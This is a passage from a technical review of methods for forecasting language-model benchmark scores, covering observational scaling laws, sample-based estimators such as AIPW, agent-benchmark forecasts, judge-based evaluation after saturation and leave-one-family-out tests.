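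Only θ_f and ν_f vary between families, so the central claim is that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Two models with the same three capability numbers should have the same accuracy on the target task, even if one needed ten times the compute. Because θ_f is also a list of three numbers, a family can be efficient at gaining programming skill but inefficient at gaining general knowledge. The claim rules out a family doing unusually well on one task for reasons its three capability numbers don't reflect, such as training on similar questions.

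Substituting the first equation into the third gives

log-odds of accuracy = (β · θ_f) × log(C) + (β · ν_f + α)

which is an ordinary scaling law with its own slope and starting point for each family. The capability numbers let the families share data without having to share a slope. A forecaster can also skip compute altogether and calculate S from benchmark scores, which makes the method usable for models whose developers keep their compute secret.

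The data covered 77 base models (models without later training to follow instructions) from 21 families, with scores on eight benchmarks. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. Within families, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. This is good support for the first equation in large families, but weaker support in a family of three, where unrelated numbers would produce an R² that high about a fifth of the time.

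#### From weaker models to stronger ones

In the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas on the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B, then predicted the performance of the other 30. They also estimated the principal components from those 47 models alone.

The first tests covered four tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent, meaning that models seemed to fail at them below a certain size and suddenly succeed above it. The tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. All the prompts contained two solved examples, so these are few-shot results. The capability numbers predicted the held-out models' performance more accurately than training compute or parameter count did.

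The fitted formulas may also explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly. The table shows four of them applied to models as efficient as Llama 2. Both rows for GSM8K, the set of school-level word problems, are for prompts that include solved examples.

| Training compute | 8.4 × 10²¹ | 8.4 × 10²² (Llama-2 7B) | 8.4 × 10²³ (Llama-2 70B) | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 2% | 84% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
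| Unscrambling words | 1% | 9% | 43% | 85% |
| GSM8K, direct answers | 2% | 6% | 17% | 38% |
| GSM8K, step-by-step reasoning | 3% | 17% | 61% | 92% |

A researcher who tested only two models, a factor of ten apart in compute, would see subtraction accuracy jump from 2% to 84%. The curve is smooth but steep, and models from other families fall between these two points. The last two rows show that prompting for step-by-step reasoning adds about 10 points for Llama-2 7B and 44 for Llama-2 70B, so a forecaster can't correct for a change of prompt by adding a constant.

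This test is easier than forecasting a future model because the formulas use the stronger models' own scores on the standard benchmarks, so only the curve from capability to accuracy has to extend beyond the data. Some of the 30 held-out models didn't require even that extrapolation, because more compute doesn't always mean a stronger model. BLOOM, for example, was held out because of its compute but scored lower than Llama-2 7B on most benchmarks. In further tests, Ruan and colleagues varied the cutoff and sometimes divided the models by accuracy on the task instead of by compute. Predictions from three capability numbers had much lower errors than predictions from compute or parameter count in seven of eight such comparisons on the emergent tasks.

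They also changed the set-up for arithmetic. With the usual cutoff, many of the weaker models already scored nearly perfectly, so the prediction was trivial. They reduced the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value and dropped GSM8K from the benchmarks used to calculate capability, since it may test the same arithmetic. Both changes make the test harder, but they chose them after looking at the data. The capability numbers also predicted accuracy better than compute did with the original cutoff.

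Another weakness of the subtraction formula is that its largest weight is on XWinograd, a multilingual test of working out what a pronoun refers to. If a model's predicted accuracy on subtraction is 50%, one extra point on XWinograd raises that prediction to 58%. It is hard to see why pronouns should matter so much for subtraction, and more likely the formula fits peculiarities of the few weak models that could subtract at all. Random error of a point or two in the XWinograd score would then cause large errors in the forecast, an example of Kearns's complaint that principal components ignore measurement error.

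There is much less evidence for tasks where models act as agents over many steps. Ruan and colleagues used instruction-tuned models, including some whose compute is unknown, and held out the top 10% on each of two agent benchmarks. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were close, but one or two models are too few to tell how large the errors usually are. When they held out the top 20% on AgentBench instead, the formula somewhat underestimated the stronger models.

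#### The preregistered forecasts

Ruan and colleagues used three capability numbers partly because three predicted best in most of their experiments, so the held-out results somewhat influenced the method. To rule out this influence, they published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on later models after four months. By 1 September they had collected 20 new models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with far more compute than any model used for fitting.

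The formulas' predictions closely matched the new models' results on the emergent tasks. They were less accurate for direct answers on GSM8K, though still better than predictions from compute. On three harder benchmarks (GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard), newly fitted formulas also extrapolated better than formulas based on compute. However, Ruan and colleagues chose these benchmarks partly because some existing models could already do them, so the results don't show whether the method could forecast a task on which every known model still scores at chance.

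This is better evidence than a split of existing models, since nobody could adjust the formulas to suit models that did not yet exist. But the formulas predict a model's accuracy from its other scores, so researchers had to wait for each model's release and run the standard benchmarks before applying them. They cannot forecast how capable future models will be. The test also covered only four months, and several of the new models, such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, were successors of models in the original data. Whether a formula works for a wholly new family is a harder question that needs a separate test, and some researchers address it by fitting scaling laws with terms for each family.

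Applying the method to a new task requires testing fairly few models. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves for GSM8K as all 47, while randomly chosen models did much worse. However, the method needs standard benchmark scores for nearly every model, so it did worse than BenchPress on a table with many missing scores.

### When a sample of questions beats a prediction

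A developer with a new model can usually run it on part of the target benchmark, which is more direct than predicting its accuracy from other benchmarks. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods for estimating a model's full score from its answers to 50 questions. They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models.

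The easy version used a random 75% of the models for fitting and the rest for testing. The hard version used the weakest 50% for fitting and the strongest 30% for testing. Each experiment was repeated 100 times. The table gives the average point error for six of the methods.

| Method | Random split | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of 50 random answers | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Regression on 50 random answers | 2.9 | 13.6 |
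| Filling in the table with principal components | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Formula with capability and difficulty | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| The same formula, blended with a weighted average | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Corrected estimator | 3.3 | 4.0 |

On the random split, regression cut the error by more than a third. For stronger models, its error was almost three times that of the plain average, which doesn't use other models' results. Only the corrected estimator beat the plain average on these models.

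Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the methods' reliance on similar models. They measured similarity by how often two models are both right or both wrong on a question, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If two models are each 80% accurate, they would agree on 68% of questions by chance. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (84 − 68) ÷ (100 − 68) = 0.5. For nearly every method except the plain average, errors tended to be larger for models less similar to the ones used for fitting.

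A calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose the fitted models have an average accuracy of 45%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a sample of 50 questions has a standard error of 7 points. The best linear prediction for such models moves each sample score about a third of the way back towards 45%, because a high score is often partly luck. If a new model has a true accuracy of 85% and gets 85% of the sample right, the same rule predicts 72%, which is 13 points too low.

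Regression also can't give credit for the hardest questions. A question that all the weak models fail doesn't distinguish between them, so it gets a weight of zero, and a strong model that answers it correctly gets no higher a prediction. This may be why adding questions helped regression so little. With 200 questions instead of 50, its error for stronger models only fell from 13.6 to 11.1 points, while the error of the plain average fell from 4.6 to 2.0.

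The formula with capability and difficulty did much better than regression. Its fixed curve rises towards 100%, so it can predict accuracies for strong models well above the fitted range. But its error of 5.1 points was still larger than the plain average's, so the results of weaker models added no useful information.

#### The corrected estimator

The method that Zhang and colleagues recommend is augmented inverse propensity weighting, or AIPW. It starts from the plain average and uses other models' results only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. If the benchmark has N questions and the model has answered n of them, the estimate is

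accuracy on the sample + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction for the unanswered questions − average prediction for the sample)

The predictions come from a regression that uses other models' results on each question to estimate the new model's result. Suppose a new model gets 80% right on 50 questions sampled from a benchmark of 1,000. The regression predicts 70% for the sample and 66% for the other 950 questions, so the sample was probably a little easier than the rest. The estimate for the whole benchmark is 80 + 0.95 × (66 − 70) = 76.2%. The regression underestimates the model by 10 points on the sample, but an error that affects both averages equally cancels out.

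AIPW is more accurate than the plain average when its regression is good, and about as accurate when the regression is useless. For stronger models, it beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks and reduced the error by an average of 12.6%, compared with 30.4% on the random split. With 200 questions, the reduction for stronger models fell to 2.3%.

Asking more questions is a good alternative. For stronger models, a plain average of 100 answers had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. Zhang and colleagues state that a plain average with twice the questions beats every other method on the random split, but by their own figures, regression with 50 questions had a lower average error there (2.9 points) than the plain average with 100 (3.3 points).

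These results are consistent with the success of observational scaling laws. Ruan and colleagues fitted a curve with only a few adjustable parameters to full benchmark scores, which are much less noisy than 50 individual answers. They also compared their predictions with ones based on compute, an easier baseline to beat than a sample of the target benchmark. If a forecaster can run the new model on even 50 questions from the target, the forecast should probably rely mostly on that sample.

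### Forecasts for models that do not exist yet

Nobody can measure a future model's capability by running it on 50 questions or calculating its principal components, so *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) forecasts capability as well. Its methods predict benchmark scores from either release date or training compute. A one-step method fits an S-shaped curve directly to the scores. A two-step method fits a straight line to the capability of the best models so far, then uses an S-shaped curve to convert capability into a score.

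They measured capability either by the first principal component of the benchmark scores, excluding the target benchmark, or by the Elo rating that Chatbot Arena calculates from people's votes. They combined each measure with three ways of predicting the score, which gave six methods.

To compare the methods, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four equal groups. For each group after the first, they fitted each method on all the earlier groups and predicted the group's scores on six benchmarks from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They counted errors only for models that set a new record. The table gives the root mean squared errors in percentage points.

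| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the first principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The best method used release date to predict the first principal component, then used that component to predict accuracy. Release date probably does well because it reflects better training methods as well as more compute. When the capability of the model under test was known, the error across all models was 6.8 points with the principal component and 8.0 with Elo. These figures aren't directly comparable to those in the table, which covers only record-setting models.

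The ranking of the methods is uncertain because few models set records, and some test periods lasted only two months. The backtest therefore gives little information about errors in a forecast nearly a year ahead.

#### The forecast for January 2026

For their actual forecast, Pimpale and colleagues used release date and Elo, since almost every leading model has an Elo rating. They forecast success on three agent benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) and RE-Bench (AI research engineering, where a score of 1 is the level of human experts). The models use tools over many steps, so these benchmarks don't measure zero-shot accuracy in the usual sense.

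The "low-elicitation" forecast assumes a simple scaffold, or harness, that gave each model two command shells and a file editor and limited it to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Some models also received a worked demonstration of another task. The "high-elicitation" forecast includes the best publicly reported results, whatever software produced them.

| Forecast for January 2026 | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
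|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast |

The paper came out nearly a year before its forecast date, so it does not include the actual results. The high forecast can be checked against the top score on a public leaderboard, but a fair check of the low forecast requires a run with the simple scaffold. The choice of scaffold makes a large difference, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

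The high forecast also had wide uncertainty. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best systems to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. A record somewhat below 87% in January 2026 would be easily consistent with that interval. On RE-Bench, the interval for reaching the human level ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any result in January 2026 would be consistent with it.

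Even these intervals may be too narrow, because they come from refitting the same kind of line and curve to resampled data, which leaves out the possibility that the trend itself changes. Pimpale and colleagues warned that models trained to reason at length could progress faster than forecast, since nearly all their data came from models without such training. Scores could also fall short of the forecast. The fitted curve for SWE-bench Verified rises towards 100%, but real scores will level off sooner if mistakes make some of the tasks impossible. Elo ratings are also meaningful only relative to the models in the pool, which change over time.

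### When the old benchmarks are saturated

Extrapolation is also harder when the benchmarks used to estimate capability are saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts (the full records of how models solved the tasks) still contain information about capability.

The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and used seven or eight reference models from one half-year to predict eight from the next. They treated a question as saturated if the three strongest reference models all answered it correctly. The prediction methods received only correct solutions to saturated questions. They had to predict each new model's capability on the remaining, harder questions, which was estimated using the logistic formula with a slope and a guessing floor.

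The best method used a language model as a judge, which compared two correct solutions to the same question and predicted which came from the more capable model. The method then converted the judge's preferences into units of capability, using comparisons between reference models of known capability.

Across the 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gives every new model the average capability of the reference models. The typical errors were therefore about 0.5 and 1.2 units of capability. On a question with a slope of 1 and a true chance of success of 50%, overestimating capability by 0.5 units raises the forecast to 62%, and overestimating it by 1.2 units raises it to 77%.

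The baseline is weak, though, because new models tend to be stronger than those from the previous half-year, which usually makes the old average too low. A straight line fitted to past capability, like the one Pimpale and colleagues used, would be a fairer comparison.

#### Errors from one period to the next

The error varied a great deal over time. The table gives mean squared errors for the judge, with the baseline in brackets.

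| Models released in | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 0.11 (1.65) | 1.61 (1.61) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Late 2024 | 0.54 (0.54) | 0.11 (0.53) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Early 2025 | 0.65 (1.16) | 3.97 (3.41) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Late 2025 | 0.17 (0.85) | 0.27 (2.23) | 0.17 (2.65) | 0.32 (1.08) |
| Early 2026 | 0.25 (0.45) | 0.57 (0.41) | 0.11 (1.64) | 0.20 (1.70) |

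The judge was no better than the baseline in four of the ten science and mathematics tests. It did much better in coding and cybersecurity, where transcripts also record how a model uses tools, but each of these two areas has only two periods.

The largest error, in mathematics in early 2025, coincided with the first reasoning models in the data. The mean squared error was 0.24 for the three new non-reasoning models and 6.20 for the five reasoning models. The method underestimated all five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units, so it would have forecast a 5% to 11% chance of success on a question that such a model had a 50% chance of solving. Hiding the reasoning text from the judge roughly halved the error, but with so few models this could be chance.

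A simpler method based on measurable features, such as transcript length, failed even worse. Its mean squared error in mathematics was 578 in that period, the square root of which is about 24 units of capability. Reasoning models write much longer answers, so a formula fitted to older models probably turned the extra length into a huge difference in estimated ability.

A change in how developers train models harmed the judge's predictions more than a rise in capability did. In the tests on recent models, the judge's errors did not clearly grow as new models moved further beyond the strongest reference model, although the errors of every other method did. A forecaster can look for changes in training before trusting an extrapolation, but it is harder to know in advance how much they will matter.

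#### Closed frontier models

Most of these tests used models with public weights, because developers of closed models usually hide the models' reasoning. A separate test therefore covered six closed models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. It hid the reasoning of every model, including the reference models. The judge beat the baseline for all six closed models and for all eight open models from early 2026.

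This is encouraging, but it covers only coding, where the method works best. Hiding the reasoning also raised the mean squared error in the main coding tests from 0.18 to 0.62, though this is still well below the baseline's 2.14.

More transcripts don't necessarily solve the problem either. In mathematics in early 2026, the judge's predictions got worse as it compared more solutions, which suggests that it repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. In one of the paper's examples, the answer to a physics question involves two values, 1 and −1. The judge preferred a solution because it contained an explicit derivation, and overlooked its false statement that the squares of the two values add up to 1.

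Removing the strongest reference models increased the error much more than removing the weakest. A forecaster with a limited budget should therefore spend it on testing the best recent models, even if that leaves fewer old and weak models in the data.

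## Tests on model families left out of the fit

Developers use different training data and methods, so a formula fitted to some developers' models may be wrong in the same way about every model in a new developer's family. This can happen even if the new models are no stronger than those in the fit. A random split of models rarely tests for this, because a test model's relatives are often in the fit. If a researcher fits the formula to a random 80% of the models, the chance that all four relatives of a test model are left out is only 0.16% (0.2⁴).

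Relatives help because their results show the error that the family shares. Suppose a predictor's error for each model has a part common to the family, with a standard deviation of f, and a part specific to that model, with a standard deviation of s. If m relatives have scores on the target benchmark and the predictor makes the best use of them, its typical error for another member is

√(s² + f² × s² ÷ (s² + m × f²))

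The table gives this error in percentage points for s = 4.

| Relatives with a score on the target | f = 3 | f = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

Leaving out one model at a time from families of five gives nearly the same error in both columns. But for a completely new family, the second predictor is much worse than the first.

### How leave-one-family-out testing works

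The researcher has to keep the whole family out of every stage of the fitting:

1. Assign each model to a family, including versions that other developers made from the same base model.
2. Remove one family.
3. Repeat every step of the fitting on the remaining families, including the choice of questions or benchmarks.
4. Give the predictor only the information about the missing family that a real forecaster would have, and predict each member's score.
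5. Put the family back, remove the next one, and repeat.

The errors for each family should appear next to the average, because one large family can dominate an average over models. An average over families instead gives a family of five models as much weight as a family of fifty.

The fourth step covers three quite different situations:

| Situation | What the forecaster knows |
|---|---|
| Some scores known | The new model's scores on other benchmarks, or its answers to part of the target benchmark |
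| One small member tested | The small model's scores, plus the size and amount of training data of the larger model |
| No scores at all | Facts such as the model's size, or text that the model has produced |

### When the new model has answered some of the questions

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) tested the easiest situation on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They estimated a model's full score on a benchmark from its answers to 10% of the questions. Their best method picks questions that help predict the full score without duplicating each other, then fits a regression that also considers pairs of questions, since getting both right may be more informative than the two answers taken separately.

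They used 30 models to choose the questions and fit the regression. In the ordinary test, these models could come from any family. In the harder test, they did five runs, each leaving out a different family: Qwen, Google, IBM Granite, Meta Llama or 01.AI. The table gives results for seven of their eight methods, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Method | Error, ordinary test | Error, new family | Rank correlation, ordinary test | Rank correlation, new family |
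|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative questions, regression with pairs | 1.90 | 1.92 | 0.939 | 0.912 |
| Informative questions, plain regression | 2.21 | 2.11 | 0.930 | 0.900 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression with pairs | 2.28 | 2.28 | 0.903 | 0.878 |
| Capability and difficulty, blended with a weighted average | 2.33 | 2.61 | 0.903 | 0.858 |
| Corrected estimator (AIPW) | 3.04 | 3.06 | 0.870 | 0.842 |
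| Plain average of random questions | 3.51 | 3.34 | 0.864 | 0.847 |
| Representative questions, weighted average | 4.54 | 5.43 | 0.844 | 0.813 |

The errors are root mean squared errors in percentage points, with more weight on benchmarks where the models' scores are close together. The correlations are Spearman correlations.

On new model families, the best method's error rose by 1%, far less than the uncertainty in the result (1.92 ± 0.18). The error of the blended formula rose by about 12%, and that of the weighted average of representative questions rose by 20%, though this last method's error on new families is uncertain by about a point either way.

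The rank correlations all fell, probably not only because the family was new. The plain average doesn't use other models' results, so a family's being new can't affect it, yet its correlation fell by 0.017, compared with 0.027 for the best method. Bowyer and colleagues suggest that models in a single family differ less in performance, which makes them harder to rank.

Another reason that leaving out a family worsens predictions only slightly is that the ordinary test included few relatives of each test model in the fit, and removing one or two can't change the fit much. The leaderboard data cover 448 models, and four of the five families have about 20 members each. If the 30 fitting models were a simple random sample, a test model from one of these four families would have an average of only 1.3 relatives among them, and a 27% chance of having none.

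Some models related to a left-out family may have been included in the fit. The family labels look like the names of developers' accounts, so a version of Llama that somebody else modified and uploaded might count as another family. The paper does not describe a search for such versions.

The new model has already answered a tenth of the target benchmark, so if its family is unusually good at the subject, those answers will usually show it. On this leaderboard, testing on models stronger than those in the fit raised the method's error much more than testing on new families did. When the method was fitted on the weakest half of the models and tested on the strongest 30%, its error rose from 1.93 to 11.36 points across seven benchmarks, and its rank correlation fell from 0.95 to 0.65.

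### When only scores on other benchmarks are available

A forecaster often has no answers from the target benchmark. For this case, *Submodular Benchmark Selection* chooses five benchmarks and predicts a model's scores on the rest from the correlations between benchmarks. To test this on a new model family, it removes one family from the data, re-estimates the correlations and chooses the benchmarks again, then predicts that family's scores.

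The table compares this with the ordinary test, which removes a random tenth of the models. The last column converts R² into a typical error, which is proportional to √(1 − R²) if the models' scores are equally spread out in both tests.

| Score table | Families removed in turn | R², ordinary test | R², new family | Change in typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 8 | 0.92 | 0.90 | +12% |
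| Open LLM Leaderboard, first version | 5 | 0.84 | 0.82 | +7% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, second version | 9 | 0.74 | 0.73 | +2% |
| HELM, MMLU subjects | 6 | 0.78 | 0.75 | +7% |
| HELM Lite | 6 | 0.72 | 0.38 | +48% |
| HELM Classic | 4 | 0.54 | 0.68 | −17% |
| Epoch AI's benchmark data | 11 | 0.48 | 0.37 | +10% |
| Nine leaderboards combined | 9 | 0.61 | 0.66 | −7% |
| BenchPress, a smaller version | 6 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0% |
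| Embedding models, March 2026 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.62 | +28% |
| Embedding models, October 2026 | 15 | 0.76 | 0.60 | +30% |

The median increase in error is 7%. Two of the tables seem to show lower error, but this probably doesn't mean that removing related models from the fit helps. The ordinary test combines the errors of all test models, while the family test averages the R² of families that have enough members, so the two tests weight models differently. Differences of a few percent in either direction therefore mean little.

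The BenchPress row also gives no evidence about new families. Its R² is close to zero in both tests because too few models have scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations. Zeng and Papailiopoulos had more success with BenchPress scores by using all of a model's known results instead of five.

The MMLU row probably understates how much leaving out a family worsens the predictions, because the family labels come from the models' names and modified versions with uninformative names stayed in the fit. The MMLU scores come from prompts with five solved examples, so they are not zero-shot accuracies.

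#### Why the result varies so much between families

The last two rows concern embedding models, which turn a text into an embedding rather than answer questions. An embedding is a list of numbers, like those Shang and colleagues used to represent questions. Programs use embeddings to search for relevant documents and to group or classify texts. The benchmark consists of 56 such tasks, and the March table has 263 models.

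For the March data, R² ranges from 0.32 for the models of Jina AI to 0.87 for those of MinishLab:

| Family | R² |
|---|---|
| Jina AI | 0.32 |
| Snowflake | 0.41 |
| intfloat | 0.49 |
| McGill NLP | 0.60 |
| Voyage AI | 0.61 |
| Sentence Transformers | 0.62 |
| Mihaiii | 0.64 |
| Alibaba NLP | 0.80 |
| BAAI | 0.85 |
| MinishLab | 0.87 |

The method chose nearly the same five tasks whichever family was left out, so most of the difference in R² comes from the families themselves. A family can have a lower R² without having larger errors, because R² also depends on how far the family's scores lie from the average of the fitted models. For example, two families might both have an average squared error of 0.2, measured in units of each benchmark's variance. If the average squared distance from the fitted models' average is 0.3 for the first family and 1.5 for the second, perhaps because all the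 second family's models are weak, their R² values are 0.33 and 0.87.

The same caution applies to MMLU, where the range is narrower, from 0.81 for the Solar models to 0.96 for models with GPT in their names. A forecaster would need each family's point error to know which families are hard to predict.

### When only one small member has been tested

A developer that has trained a small model may want to forecast a larger one before paying to train it. The larger model has no scores on any benchmark, so the previous methods don't apply. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, designed a scaling law for this situation. It assumes that a few skills determine all the benchmark scores. For each skill,

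skill = family term + b₁ × log(size) + b₂ × log(tokens) + b₃ × log(size) × log(tokens)

where size is the number of parameters and tokens measures the amount of training text. The skills then determine the score on each benchmark:

score = c + (1 − c) × σ(w₁ × skill₁ + w₂ × skill₂ + … + constant)

Here c is the guessing floor, and the weights w describe how much the benchmark depends on each skill. In the more flexible version, the curve σ can have a different shape for each benchmark.

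The values b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the same for every family, and only the family term differs. This term captures everything about a developer's methods that model size and the number of training tokens don't, such as the quality of the training data. Ruan and colleagues instead let both the intercept and the slope vary by family, which requires scores from several models in each family.

A simplified case with one skill, a weight of 1 and no guessing shows how one small model is enough. In this case, the large model's skill is 1.5 higher than the small model's in every family.

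| Small model's score | Log-odds of the small model | Log-odds of the large model | Predicted score of the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.41 | 1.09 | 75% |
| 50% | 0 | 1.50 | 82% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.91 | 87% |

Without any scores from the family, the forecaster could only assume an average family term, perhaps the one in the middle row. Testing the small model lets the forecaster measure the term instead.

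The measurement is unreliable if the small model scores close to chance. On a test with four options, scores of 27% and 29% are 0.72 apart in log-odds once the guessing floor is removed. If the large model's skill is 3.5 higher, the two scores lead to forecasts of 61% and 74%, so a two-point difference that could easily be noise becomes a 13-point difference in the forecast.

Sharing skills across benchmarks reduces this problem. The small model may be close to chance on a hard science test but well above it on an easier one, and both results help estimate the same family terms. Sharing skills also leaves fewer parameters to estimate. With 12 benchmarks, 30 families and three skills, the simpler version of Sloth has 159 parameters, compared with 396 for a rival formula that has a separate family term for each benchmark.

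#### How well it worked

Maia Polo and colleagues collected scores for 30 model families on 12 benchmarks from both versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each test family, they kept only the smallest model in the fit and predicted the scores of the rest. They also left closely related models out of the fit. For instance, when they tested a family of base models, they removed the developer's instruction-tuned versions, and vice versa.

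Sloth's point errors were often lower than those of formulas based on total training compute, and similar to or lower than those of a version with size and tokens but no shared skills. Results were much the same when the fit included the two smallest members of the test family. These results support sharing skills between benchmarks, but they don't measure how much error increases on a new family, because they compare formulas rather than familiar and unfamiliar families.

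The separation was also incomplete. The rules prevent testing on Llama 2 when Llama 3 is in the fit, but they allow Llama 2 to stay in the fit when Llama 3 is the test family. A developer's earlier models could therefore still help to predict its later ones.

The riskiest assumption is that every family gains equally from the same increase in size and tokens. If the new family's skill rises by 2.0 instead of 1.5 and its small model scores 40%, its large model will score 83%, and the forecast of 75% will be 8 points too low. Testing one small model can't reveal this error, because it takes at least two models to measure how fast a family's skill rises.

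Some families do have different slopes. On MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, scores hardly rise with model size in the Pythia family but rise steeply in Qwen2. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training text, which was small for Pythia and large for Qwen2. They therefore include the last term in the skill formula, which lets size matter more when there are more training tokens. They acknowledge that the pattern doesn't always hold, and a family's data or training method could also affect its slope.

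The forecaster has to know the size and number of training tokens of both the small tested model and the target, and many developers keep these figures secret. The small model should also have had the same kind of training as the target. In the families shown, instruction training greatly increased instruction-following skill but had smaller and less consistent effects on reasoning and knowledge. A small base model is therefore a poor guide to how well a large chat model will follow instructions.

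Sloth can also forecast a task outside the 12 benchmarks if other models have taken it. The researchers left the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3 70B out of the fit and predicted their skills from model size and number of training tokens. They used other models' results on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, to convert these skills into scores. The forecasts were reasonably close, but two closely related models are too few to estimate a typical error.

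### When the family has no scores

If no model in a family has test results, a forecaster can still use size and training tokens, with the same family term for every family. Maia Polo and colleagues found that this works nearly as well as the full formula on some benchmarks. On others the family-specific term matters, and a forecaster can't tell from size or token count whether a new developer is better or worse than average.

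Another source of information is text that the new model produces. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted a method that biologists use to work out how populations are related. They gave each model 128 short fragments of mathematical text or computer code and had it continue each one 32 times. They compared only the first four characters, because models divide words into tokens in different ways. The similarity of two models is

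Σ p₁p₂ ÷ √(Σ p₁² × Σ p₂²)

where p₁ and p₂ are the frequencies of the same continuation in the two models, and the sums run over all fragments and continuations. Suppose there is only one fragment, which one model continues with "vote" 80% of the time and "then" 20% of the time, while the other chooses each half the time. Their similarity is 0.86. If they never produced the same continuation, it would be 0.

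The procedure doesn't require marking the continuations as right or wrong. It takes 4,096 short queries per model, which together contain about a tenth of the text needed to run MMLU.

The researchers reduced each model's similarities to 15 numbers and fitted an S-shaped formula to predict benchmark scores from them. They fitted it on all families but one and predicted the scores of the family they had left out. The table gives the Pearson correlations between predicted and actual scores over about 100 models from nine families.

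| Benchmark | Solved examples in the prompt | Similarity from mathematical text | Similarity from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 25 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| HellaSwag | 10 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| MMLU | 5 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| TruthfulQA | None | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| WinoGrande | 5 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

The paper gives an average of 0.68. TruthfulQA, the only zero-shot test, has the lowest average of the six. This may be due more to its subject, common misconceptions, than to the prompt. The table lists the leaderboard's prompt settings, but the GPT models' scores come from other sources that used different settings.

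A correlation of 0.68 is impressive for a method that needs no marked answers, but it allows large errors. Even after the best straight-line correction, the typical error would be 73% of the standard deviation of the scores, since √(1 − 0.68²) = 0.73. For MMLU, where the correlation is 0.88, it would be 47%. A forecaster couldn't make that correction for a new family without scores from that family, so the real errors could be larger. Yax and colleagues do not report a point error.

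#### The correlations inside each family

Differences between families may account for part of the 0.68, so Yax and colleagues also calculated the correlation within each family. Nine families, six benchmarks and two kinds of text gave 108 correlations, which averaged 0.64.

The 0.68 and the 0.64 do not come from two different tests. In both cases the researchers describe leaving the whole family out of the fit. The first figure includes differences between families, while the second removes them and gives every family equal weight. Because the second is nearly as high, the method must do more than tell families apart. (Some captions in the appendix mention leaving out only the model being predicted, which would make both tests easier.)

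The average hides large differences. These are correlations for MMLU, with similarity measured from mathematical text:

| Family | Models | Correlation inside the family |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 21 | 0.61 |
| Qwen | 18 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | 14 | 0.90 |
| GPT | 12 | 0.97 |
| Pythia | 11 | 0.18 |
| OPT | 8 | 0.31 |
| Gemma | 8 | 0.96 |
| Falcon | 6 | 0.93 |
| Bloom | 5 | 0.23 |

Some low values may arise because the models in a family hardly differ. The Bloom models score from 26% to 38% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while the Falcon models score from 25% to 70%. Results for families with few models are also very uncertain. With six models, a correlation of 0.93 has a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 0.99.

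The method may also overestimate or underestimate the accuracy of some families as a whole. On WinoGrande, with mathematical text, the correlation was at least 0.87 within seven of the nine families, but only 0.72 over all models.

Model size may also explain much of the predictions' success within families. The OPT models range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, and larger models tend to score higher. Yax and colleagues do not compare their predictions with ones based on size alone, so it is unclear how much the generated text improves predictions when a model's size is public.

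### A shared base model as a common cause

Many models on public leaderboards are modified versions of a few base models with public weights, which anyone can fine-tune (continue training on new examples). A base model affects the scores of all its modified versions on every benchmark, so scores on two benchmarks can correlate even if progress on one never leads to progress on the other.

Suppose the base model accounts for 80% of the variance in each of two benchmarks, good base models are good at both, and fine-tuning affects the two independently. The correlation between the benchmarks is then 0.8 across all models but 0 among descendants of the same base. A forecaster can use the first benchmark to predict how a descendant of a new base will score on the second, as long as that base has the usual balance of strengths, but not to predict which of two fine-tuned versions of the same base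 will score higher on the second.

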